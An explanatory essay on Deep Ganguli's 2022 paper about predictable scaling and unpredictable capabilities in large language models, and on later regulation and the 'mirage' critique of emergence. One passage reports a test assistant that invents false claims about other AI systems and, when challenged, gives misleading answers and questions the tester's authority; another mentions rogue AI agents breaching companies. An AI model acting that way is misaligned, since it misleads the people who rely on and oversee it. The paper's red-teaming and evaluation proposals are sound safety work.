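# Deep Ganguli on emergent capabilities and the difficulty of governing AI systems that surprise their makers

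## What did Ganguli and his co-authors say can and cannot be predicted about large AI models?

Deep Ganguli is a research scientist at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He founded and leads its Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people and institutions. Before that he was research director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI. He changed course after May 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), he said he was struck that GPT-3 could solve problems without any explicit training examples of them. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025) describes him worrying over the results one night, seeing no sign that progress would slow, and deciding that he had to get involved.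 His friend Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, recruited him to Anthropic.

In February 2022 Ganguli, Clark, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 27 colleagues published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper about what this kind of surprise means for society. They argued that a developer planning a bigger model can forecast fairly well how good it will be on average, but not which particular things it will be able to do, what people will ask of it, or what it will produce in reply. Anthropic (2022) wrote in a short memo for policymakers with the same title that "developers can't tell you precisely what new behaviors will emerge".

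### Parameters, loss and scaling laws

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training shows the model text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters to make those words more probable. The model's average error at this task is called its loss. A lower loss means better predictions, but loss never reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable.

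A scaling law is a fitted formula that forecasts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power spent. Ganguli and colleagues relied on one that Jared Kaplan and others published in 2020, and five of that paper's ten authors also co-wrote the 2022 paper. It is a power law, which for model size has the form L = a × N^(−b), where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log L = log a − b log N. Each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, so a developer can train several small models, fit a line to their results and extend it to predict the loss of a far larger one. This works only if data and computing power grow along with size. Ganguli and colleagues compare the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of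 any one limits the result.

### The four claims

The paper is based on four claims about large generative models. General performance improves smoothly and predictably with scale. Performance on a specific task can nevertheless make an "abrupt jump", rising sharply after little or no progress at smaller sizes. Models accept any input on any subject, so whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until somebody happens to type a prompt that reveals them. Outputs are also hard to predict, even when the model, topic and question are fixed. The last two claims describe a model's open-endedness, which is why no list of its uses or behaviours is ever complete.

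That leaves a developer with three kinds of surprise, which are easily confused but call for different precautions. Developers can't predict an abrupt jump in ability by extrapolating from smaller models, because tests on those models show no sign of it. An ability nobody has looked for may have grown gradually, and a test could have revealed it. Variable outputs are a problem even for known abilities, since a model that has given ten acceptable answers may still give an unacceptable one next.

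### What a developer can forecast

Loss falls smoothly along the fitted curve, with tiny deviations, over several orders of magnitude. Lower loss also tends to go with better scores on practical tasks, but Ganguli and colleagues describe this relationship as a loose correlation that holds on average. They add in a footnote that it implies nothing about any particular task.

Ganguli ran an experiment to show what such forecasts are useful for. He used a public dataset of a million film ratings, in which about 6,000 people had rated about 4,000 films from 1 to 5. He held back 10,000 ratings and asked language models of increasing size to predict them. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation, listed films the person had already rated, and ended just before the missing rating. The prediction was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned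 to each.

The typical error (root mean square error) fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Random guessing gives 1.91, predicting each film's average rating gives 0.98, and the best specialised system of the time reached 0.82. Extending the trend, Ganguli and colleagues estimated that a language model used this way would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system, more than 4,500 times the size of GPT-3. Such a model would be absurdly large, so a developer could conclude from the estimate that this approach was not worth paying for.

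The argument about what can be predicted has held up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that scaling laws now have more than a decade of evidence behind them. He runs a company that depends on those laws continuing to hold, and his claim is stronger than the one he and his co-authors made in 2022. He now writes that the laws predict growth in general cognitive capabilities, whereas in the earlier paper they wrote that the laws predict loss, which capabilities track only loosely.

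### Abrupt jumps

Ganguli and colleagues say that a model's performance on one task can change quickly while its overall performance changes slowly, because any one task is a tiny slice of everything the model might output. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day because single data points vary much more than broad averages.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when its ability at one task jumps abruptly. As an invented example, suppose the answers to arithmetic problems make up one word in 100,000 of the text used to measure loss, and a larger model goes from hopeless to perfect on them, cutting its loss on those words from 5 to 0. The overall loss falls by 0.00005, which nobody would see on a curve that runs from about 7 down to between 2 and 3. The example does not help predict when a jump will come, and the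 authors concede that they do not know when or why jumps happen.

Their evidence is three results that other groups had already published. The best known is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Every version of the model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported the experiment in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave each model 2,000 random problems of each type. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, they searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The model's mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which suggests an attempt at calculation. An answer counted only if it matched exactly, and critics later objected mainly to this all-or-nothing metric.

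The jump in accuracy also came at different model sizes depending on how many digits the numbers had. At 13 billion parameters, the model got two-digit addition right about half the time, and at 175 billion it got it right every time. But the larger model still solved only about a quarter of four-digit problems and about a tenth of five-digit ones.

The size at which an ability appears also changes between generations of models. In tests for *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how language models do sums, openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition, with no special training in arithmetic. In 2020, only the full-size GPT-3, which is about twenty times larger, could do this. If a regulator had written a rule then that assumed addition appears somewhere above 13 billion parameters, it would have been out of date within five years.

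The second example is how Gopher, a model that DeepMind described in 2021, scored on MMLU. This test has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing earns 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared this with the predictions of 73 competitive forecasters, who on average had expected the best score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher passed the June 2022 figure half a year early, so the forecasters had also slightly underestimated progress.

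But DeepMind trained Gopher in six sizes, with none between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether performance jumped suddenly or rose steadily over that fortyfold increase. Four or five intermediate models would have traced a steady rise if there was one. Reading comprehension shows the same pattern across the same gap. On a set of high-school exam passages, the 417-million, 1.4-billion and 7.1-billion models scored 27%, 26% and 31%, and the 280-billion model scored 72%. GPT-3 has a smaller version of the same problem, with no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

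The third example is arguably better evidence of abruptness than the other two, though it looks the least dramatic. A family of Google models wrote short computer programs to solve set problems. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. Because this rise took place over a single doubling, gaps between the model sizes tested cannot explain it.

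Ganguli and colleagues write that, in their experience, jumps in performance occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare, and they call this observation anecdotal. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 test tasks contributed by researchers across the field, provided a more systematic count. Quanta Magazine reports that about 5% of these tasks showed sudden breakthroughs at some model size. Results also varied by task within GPT-3. When Brown and colleagues asked the models to unscramble words, performance mostly grew smoothly with size, but no model of any size could read a word spelled backwards.

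### Abilities nobody has looked for

"To study emergent phenomena, you have to have a case in mind," Ganguli told Quanta Magazine. His point was that researchers find an emergent ability, one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, only if they think to test for it. The 2022 paper gives the commercial example of AI Dungeon, a text-based fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that the right inputs could steer the game to any topic, which gave them back-door access to all of GPT-3 through a product that seemed to have one narrow purpose.

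For their harmful example, Ganguli and his colleagues chose predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend, because the harm would be flagrant. Nobody was known to be using language models for this task. Ganguli and his colleagues say language models should not be used for it, and they agree with critics who think machine learning should not be used for it at all.

The comparison was with COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime within two years. It uses 137 facts about a person. Race is not one of them, though some may be correlated with it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores and later criminal records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. Two years later Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of such defendants to people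 with little or no experience of criminal justice, and found their predictions about as inaccurate and biased as the software's.

Ganguli gave language models the description that Dressel and Farid had given people, and asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The description included the defendant's sex, age, current charge, number of earlier convictions and juvenile record, and a second version added race. Before each question, the prompt included 50 descriptions with their true outcomes, a random sample of less than 1% of the data. Ganguli then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", and checked the result against what the defendant had done.

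Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, and including race made no significant difference to its accuracy. Bias also rose with model size. The authors measured it by dividing the false positive rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the system had marked as future offenders. A ratio of 1 would be fair by this measure. The ratio was 1.92 for COMPAS, and for the largest language model it was 1.5 when the description left race out and 2.21 when it included race. The authors suggest that the model was combining bias in the 50 examples with bias it had absorbed from its general training text.

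The language model wrongly predicted reoffending less often than COMPAS did. With race included, its false positive rates were 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, against 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (The ratio of the model's two rates is about 2.4, not the 2.21 that Ganguli and his co-authors report.) Its overall accuracy was still lower, so it must have missed more of the people who did reoffend. The ratio of predictive accuracy between the two groups showed no clear trend with model size. Ganguli and his co-authors also point out that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, that datasets like this one contain many measurement errors and biases and are a poor basis for claims about real courts, and that a precise comparison with COMPAS is impossible because it is proprietary and its workings are secret.

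The false positive ratio began to rise at around 12 billion parameters and, as Ganguli and his co-authors describe it, rose smoothly from there, although they somewhat confusingly introduce the experiment as a case of "abrupt emergence". Their better point is that a system trained only to continue text could do the task at all, with 50 examples and a prompt that other researchers had written for human volunteers. No engineer at Anthropic had set out to build a recidivism predictor, and before the experiment the company had no particular reason to know that it had one. The model was mediocre at the task, about as good as an untrained person, which limits how alarming the result is in itself. But a developer who never thinks of a use will not find out whether the model is good or bad at it.

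Ganguli has at times put more emphasis on sudden changes. He told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that some harmful behaviours appear abruptly, citing a different test of social bias on which, he said, "larger models abruptly become more biased". In the same interview he said that researchers could not yet tell in which applications harm would arise smoothly and in which unpredictably, a statement that fits his own recidivism data better than the first.

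### Variable outputs

Ganguli and his co-authors note that unpredictable replies are arguably more familiar and more widely studied than abilities that stay hidden until the right input comes along. In their example, a researcher asks a 52-billion-parameter assistant to say something offensive, and it lists offences supposedly committed by other AI systems. Two of those systems, IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, had real problems after release, but the assistant gets the details wrong. When asked whether it is sure, it gives misleading answers and questions the authority of the person asking. Although the request was clear, a tester could hardly have known in advance what to check the reply for.

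Ganguli also measured how often models produce toxic text, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. He took 1,000 snippets from the internet, half of them toxic, and had models of each size continue every snippet 25 times. An automatic detector then scored the continuations from 0 to 1. After he controlled for the toxicity of the snippet, scores rose smoothly with model size, by a few hundredths of a point. Rae and colleagues had seen a similar trend when they gave Gopher toxic prompts, and had found that larger models were also better at recognising toxicity. Ganguli and colleagues warn that such detectors can be biased against some minority groups, and that it is unclear how people would perceive a difference of this size.

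Toxicity is an awkward example of unpredictability, because average toxicity followed a trend about as regular as a scaling law. Individual replies remain unpredictable, so a company could have forecast that its next model would be slightly more toxic overall, but not which customers would see the toxic replies.

### Who did which part

According to the paper's contribution statement, Clark, Ganguli and Amodei wrote the text, though people often attribute the argument to Ganguli, the first of its thirty authors. Ganguli ran the experiments behind the four claims, made the figures and helped frame and write the main arguments. In the February 2022 version, Ganguli and colleagues describe this work in more detail, listing the recidivism, toxicity and film-rating analyses as his and crediting Clark with detailed guidance on them. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder known for research on the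 inner workings of neural networks, supplied many of the ideas about how abilities can appear abruptly at different scales.

Clark conceived the first drafts and is the corresponding author. He also developed the main arguments of the paper's second half, about why companies would keep building and releasing such models despite the uncertainty, and what governments and laboratories should do about it.

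## Why would unpredictable capabilities make release decisions and regulation harder?

Ganguli and colleagues begin the policy half of the 2022 paper, which Clark shaped more than Ganguli did, by arguing that scaling laws make a large model an unusually safe investment. A developer can estimate the cost of training and roughly how much better the model will be, whereas speculative research often needs an open-ended sum for an uncertain return. But the developer can't predict particular abilities this way, and may discover some of them only after customers have the model.

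A developer can tolerate not knowing which abilities a new model will gain, because revenue depends on average performance. A search company doesn't need to know which queries a better model will improve, as long as it improves enough of them. But harm often depends on particular abilities, and one dangerous ability can matter a great deal even if all the others are harmless. An accurate revenue forecast therefore tells a developer little about risk.

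### Why companies release models they do not fully understand

Ganguli and colleagues add two motives to the economic one. The first is scientific, because researchers need large models to test new algorithms and study what AI could do for healthcare, education and law. The second is prestige. An impressive model advertises its maker, attracts scarce engineers, helps sell unrelated services and can be a source of national pride.

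As evidence, they list the models announced after GPT-3. By January 2022, twenty months later, companies in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Britain had announced nine more language models of broadly similar size. The list is good evidence of a race to build and announce large models, but weaker evidence of a race to release them, because the public could not use every model on it. One of their examples of a careless release is Microsoft's Tay, which went public without proper scrutiny in 2016, four years before GPT-3, and produced hateful language.

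The high cost of training large models limits who can build them, but it doesn't make those developers more careful about releasing them. About ten years before the paper, a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its time, on a desktop computer for a few thousand dollars, while GPT-3 cost an estimated several million.

Ganguli and colleagues also count the lack of standards as a barrier. In 2022 nobody had agreed on what made a release safe, so each developer had to write its own policy. "We are, in a sense, building the plane as it is taking off," they write. A cautious company might hesitate without standards, but one that is keen to launch can decide for itself that its model is ready, and outsiders have no agreed test they can use to challenge that decision.

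### The five recommendations

None of the paper's five recommendations is a ban or a licence, and most are about finding out more.

The first is to give academics more computing power, for example through subsidised "national research clouds", so that people without a product to sell can study large models. Ganguli and colleagues note that training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion. That comparison was out of date within eighteen months. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and estimated that the next large step in scale would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone.

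They also want developers to get better at red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. They suggest combining fixed sets of difficult inputs with long conversations between people and the model, publishing the methods, and awarding prizes to anyone who finds a repeatable way to break a system.

Ganguli and colleagues ask funders to support evaluation tools that search across many prompts for abilities nobody has listed. Of the paper's recommendations, this one fits its argument most closely, because most tests are fixed sets of questions that measure an ability somebody has already thought of.

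The paper proposes studying how often abrupt jumps in ability happen, on which kinds of task, and whether any early sign comes before them. It suggests mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, as one way to find out. If researchers found a reliable early sign, a developer could anticipate a jump, whereas red teaming and evaluation can only detect an ability that is already there.

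The last recommendation, on governance, is the vaguest. A company might set up an oversight body with the power to criticise it publicly, or give board seats to civil society representatives. Industry could agree on voluntary practices that governments later turn into law, and governments could monitor the systems in use and support independent auditors. Ganguli and colleagues do not say what finding should stop a release, the decision a regulator would most need help with. Anthropic repeated all five recommendations in its September 2022 memo summarising their paper.

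### What this means for different kinds of rule

In his March 2023 interview with Quanta Magazine, Ganguli said that harm may arise "either smoothly or unpredictably". He also said that studying emergence requires having "a case in mind", and that "it's hard to know in advance how these models will be used or deployed". A regulator therefore cannot test a model for every use that might cause harm.

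Ganguli did not go on to say what laws should look like. But his remarks do create problems for three common kinds of rule.

Some laws regulate a product according to its declared purpose, for example with strict checks on software for criminal courts and light ones on games. AI Dungeon would have counted as a game, even though people could use it to reach GPT-3. The language model that Ganguli tested on predicting reoffending had no such declared purpose. A purpose-based law would cover a court that openly bought a tool for predicting reoffending, but not an official who asked a general assistant for the same prediction.

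A regulator could instead require every model to pass a fixed list of tests. These can catch abrupt jumps in the listed abilities, as long as they are run on the finished model and not on a smaller one. If an ability grows smoothly, the regulator can also use results from earlier models to anticipate it and set a limit with some margin. But the list won't cover abilities that its writers didn't think of.

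One-time approval is also weak because a model's abilities can change after it is tested. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Google Brain found that a model could solve a mathematical word problem when prompted to explain its reasoning, but failed without that prompt. An examiner who tested the model before anyone knew about this technique would have recorded that it couldn't solve the problem. Anderljung and colleagues list other ways to improve a model's abilities after release, such as training it further on specialised data or connecting it to a search engine. They also mention a user who discovered, years after GPT-3's release, that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

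### How the idea entered policy

*Frontier AI Regulation* is a white paper with 24 listed authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues call the idea the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and define it as the chance that dangerous capabilities will "arise unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release. They support it with the same contrast that the 2022 paper draws between overall performance and abrupt jumps.

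They hardly credit the 2022 paper for it, though. The main text cites later work on emergent abilities, and the 2022 paper appears only in an appendix, next to the critique that calls such abilities a mirage. The white paper is therefore poor evidence that Ganguli's argument directly changed policy thinking. The people involved did overlap, since the authors thank Clark for feedback and quote Amodei in a footnote saying that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

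Anderljung and colleagues make stronger recommendations to governments than those in the 2022 paper. They propose safety standards, reporting duties for developers and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Developers would assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts examine it, and repeat the assessment whenever important new information emerged. They also suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations.

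Any such law has to say which models it covers, but the authors admit that no rigorous method can show in advance whether a planned model will be dangerous. One option they offer is a threshold of computing power, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations during training. Developers know this figure before training starts, so the law can use it as a stand-in for the danger they can't reliably predict. The threshold will cover many harmless models. It will also miss a growing number of dangerous ones, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power.

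Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. In his June 2026 essay, he writes that not knowing what form AI's effects would take "made it difficult to design the right policies", even for governments that wanted to act. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He says a law written ahead of the evidence in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless duties on companies while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results.

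Amodei now thinks disclosure alone is no longer enough, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. He wants the United States to regulate advanced models as it does aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic shares this position, but Ganguli called for nothing so specific in the 2022 paper or his Quanta interview.

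His account also shows that a government that waits until a danger is clearly defined will usually write its rules after the first model with that ability already exists. The aircraft comparison has a weakness, since an aviation inspector knows what an aeroplane is for and what flying it involves, but nobody has an equivalent description of a general-purpose model. The power to reverse a release matters more for AI than the comparison suggests, because it still helps when the tests have missed something.

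### What the European and American rules could catch

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not depend on a declared purpose. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by red teaming, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure that Anderljung and colleagues suggested.

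These rules are reasonably well suited to abrupt jumps. They cover a large model based on the computing power used to train it, before anyone knows what it can do, and its maker must then test that model rather than a smaller related one. Red teaming and incident reports also give the Commission some chance of learning about abilities nobody had looked for, and it can act after release. The rules are less suited to individual harmful replies, because no evaluation can sample everything a model might say. The Commission will mostly hear about those replies after they have done damage.

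The American arrangement is much narrower. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before they distribute the model more widely to trusted partners, according to TechTarget.

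The White House finalised the framework in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The text remains secret. Conner wrote in October (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a participating company may share its model with foreign governments. If sharing is not allowed, European officials could find it harder to examine American models early.

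People disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, is also by Conner, who works for that left-leaning think tank, so the two articles are not independent. The events he describes are on the public record. The order states that it creates no compulsory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. After these events, a developer would be taking a risk by treating a government request as optional.

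The classified test can catch an abrupt jump in hacking ability, because officials try the new model itself, but it can't catch a jump in any other ability. As McDermott describes it, a model is covered because of its hacking score, so one that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at designing pathogens would not be covered. Officials have hacking as a case in mind, to use Ganguli's phrase, because Mythos had already shown them what to look for.

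Thirty days is also a short time to find an ability that players, customers or criminals might take years to discover. The government's export controls showed that it can force a model off the market after release, which would help if such an ability were discovered late. But that power is not part of the voluntary framework, and the government has published no standard for when it would use it.

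### The case for acting where people use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that controlling models is the right aim. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that new abilities change society only after companies build products around them and people adopt those products, which they expect to take decades. They think risk is best handled where people use AI systems. For catastrophic risks, they mainly favor resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

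This objection is serious because resilience does not depend on predicting what a model will do. A hospital with trained staff and a working backup is protected against many failures that no tester listed. If capabilities are as unpredictable as Ganguli and his co-authors say, that is a reason to spend more on such protection and perhaps less on trying to certify models in advance. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulating developers, concede part of the point. They write that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context its developer cannot see, since the same copywriting skill can serve a company's internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

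Ganguli told Quanta Magazine, "We're studying how people are actually using these systems," and said that his colleagues spent a lot of time chatting with their models to learn when to trust them. The 2022 paper recommends that governments monitor AI systems already in use. Most of its recommendations are meant to reduce uncertainty, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a policy goal in its own right.

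The disagreement is about timing and who can act. AI Dungeon's makers controlled how they deployed GPT-3 but still gave players access to all of the model's capabilities. A bank or hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but a criminal can use a model that finds software flaws without waiting for any institution to change its habits. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades is convincing for economic effects but much less so for hacking, where defenders need to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Executive Order 14409 combines the two approaches. Besides the early access to new models, it directs agencies to strengthen the government's own systems against attacks that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That work is useful whether or not officials correctly predict what the next model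 can do.

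## Does the argument survive the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), a year after Ganguli's paper, that many reported jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. Their critique weakens the claim in Ganguli's paper about abrupt jumps but hardly affects its other three claims. Later research, some of it by the same critics, has shown that a smoother score doesn't always make an ability easier to forecast.

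### What counts as emergent

The definition at issue comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a chart, scores stay close to random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues list dozens of examples, including GPT-3's addition, and cite Ganguli's 2022 paper for the point that performance on some tasks can't be predicted.

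One of their examples shows experts misjudging what a larger model would do. Even the full-size GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

The word "emergent" also has a broader meaning. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in the sense that it is "discovered, not designed". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo dispute that abilities arrive suddenly and unpredictably, but not that they are emergent in this broader sense.

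### How steady progress can look like a jump

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a correct answer has n tokens and the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is pⁿ, and the average number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). For a five-token answer, the two measures behave very differently:

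| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 20% to 50% adds only three percentage points to the all-or-nothing score, while raising it from 50% to 80% adds thirty. The average number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5 in both cases.

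According to scaling laws, a model's loss per token, L, falls smoothly as the model grows. The model's probability of producing the right token is e^(−L), so its chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is e^(−nL). A score that requires a perfect answer therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, and the climb comes later for longer answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent, as this calculation assumes, but say the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

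Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a success rate of 0.03% gets about three answers right in 10,000, so it will probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. Researchers may then conclude that it can't do the task at all.

### The three tests of the critique

The critics first tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, scores for longer answers jumped as the models got larger. But when the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the same answers improved steadily with model size. With more test problems, they also found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers. However, four models are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially with none between 6.7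 billion and 175 billion parameters.

They then looked at the BIG-bench collection of tasks. The emergent abilities Wei had listed by hand appeared under only 4 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of them. One was exact match, and the other gave a point if the model put the most probability on the right option in a multiple-choice question. That share would be weaker evidence that emergence is a mirage if most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics anyway.

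The critics ran a more direct check on LaMDA, a Google model whose answers were public. LaMDA's jumps in performance disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The critics also warn that some jumps may be flukes, because researchers have compared so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They estimate about a million combinations, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to about 90,000.

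For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply at a certain network size. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that one did so in any particular language model.

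Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that nothing in their paper rules out real ones. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), published by Stanford HAI, where Ganguli had been research director. He said of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". His experiments don't support that much confidence, because he and his colleagues rescored existing models and did not forecast the abilities of a future one.

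### What is left of the 2022 examples

The critics quote Ganguli and colleagues as a source of the claim they dispute, and all three examples of jumps in the 2022 paper used all-or-nothing scores. The critique explains some of these jumps better than others.

The metric might explain some of GPT-3's jump in addition. If we make the rough assumption that each sum is three independent digits, GPT-3's accuracy of under 1%, then 8%, then 80% would correspond to getting each digit right less than 22% of the time, then 43%, then 93%. This rise is much gentler, and the ability no longer appears from nothing. But the last step is still large, and the gap between model sizes makes it impossible to say how sudden it was.

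The program-writing example may be the easiest to explain away, even though it looked like the best evidence of abruptness. If a working program needed 50 correct tokens in a row, the reported rise from 6% to 13% would require accuracy per token to rise only from 94.5% to 96%. Real programs vary in length and a task can have many correct solutions, but the calculation shows how a small gain in accuracy per token can double the share of programs that work.

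The multiple-choice exam, MMLU, is harder to explain this way because each answer is a single letter, so errors can't compound across tokens. Each question still has a cutoff, since a slight shift in probability can turn a wrong choice into a right one. But different questions should cross that cutoff at different model sizes, so averaging thousands of them should smooth out the total. The critics couldn't check this because Gopher was private, and they could test only arithmetic directly.

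The critique does not apply to abilities nobody has looked for, because somebody has to choose a task before anyone can choose a better metric for it. The makers of AI Dungeon had no reason to measure most of what players got GPT-3 to do. The critique also does not make individual replies more predictable, and it relies on the 2022 paper's first claim, that overall performance improves smoothly.

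### Moral self-correction at 22 billion parameters

In February 2023, two months before the critique appeared, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues reported an emergent ability in Anthropic's models in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They found that models could give less biased answers just because they were asked to, and that this ability "emerges at 22B model parameters". They tested eight model sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on human feedback to act as helpful assistants.

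Their first experiment used questions that a model can't answer from the information given. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model relying on stereotypes will pick the grandfather. A bias score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every definite answer follows a stereotype. Without special instructions, scores stayed near 0 up to 22 billion parameters and then rose abruptly to about 0.2. Telling the largest model to avoid stereotypes cut its score by about 43%, and having it first reason about how to do so cut it by about 84%.

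This score depends on which answers the models choose, so the mirage critique could apply. A simpler problem is that the smaller models showed almost no bias on this test, so their scores can't show whether they could correct bias.

The other two experiments used probabilities, so a strict pass mark can't explain their results. In one, models filled in a pronoun for a worker such as a nurse, and the researchers compared the probability of a female pronoun with the real share of women in that job. The best evidence for the threshold is that an instruction to avoid stereotypes weakened the link between the two only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

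In the last experiment, a law professor asked the model whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. Without the step-by-step reasoning, models with fewer than 52 billion parameters were almost equally likely to admit Black and white students. At 52 billion, the model was about 15% less likely to admit Black students, or about 5% more likely if told to ignore race. The change was abrupt, but it came at 52 billion parameters, not 22 billion. Ganguli and his co-authors also note that long training on human feedback makes a model's outputs less varied. If that training pushes nearly all the probability onto one answer, even a probability can behave like an all-or-nothing score.

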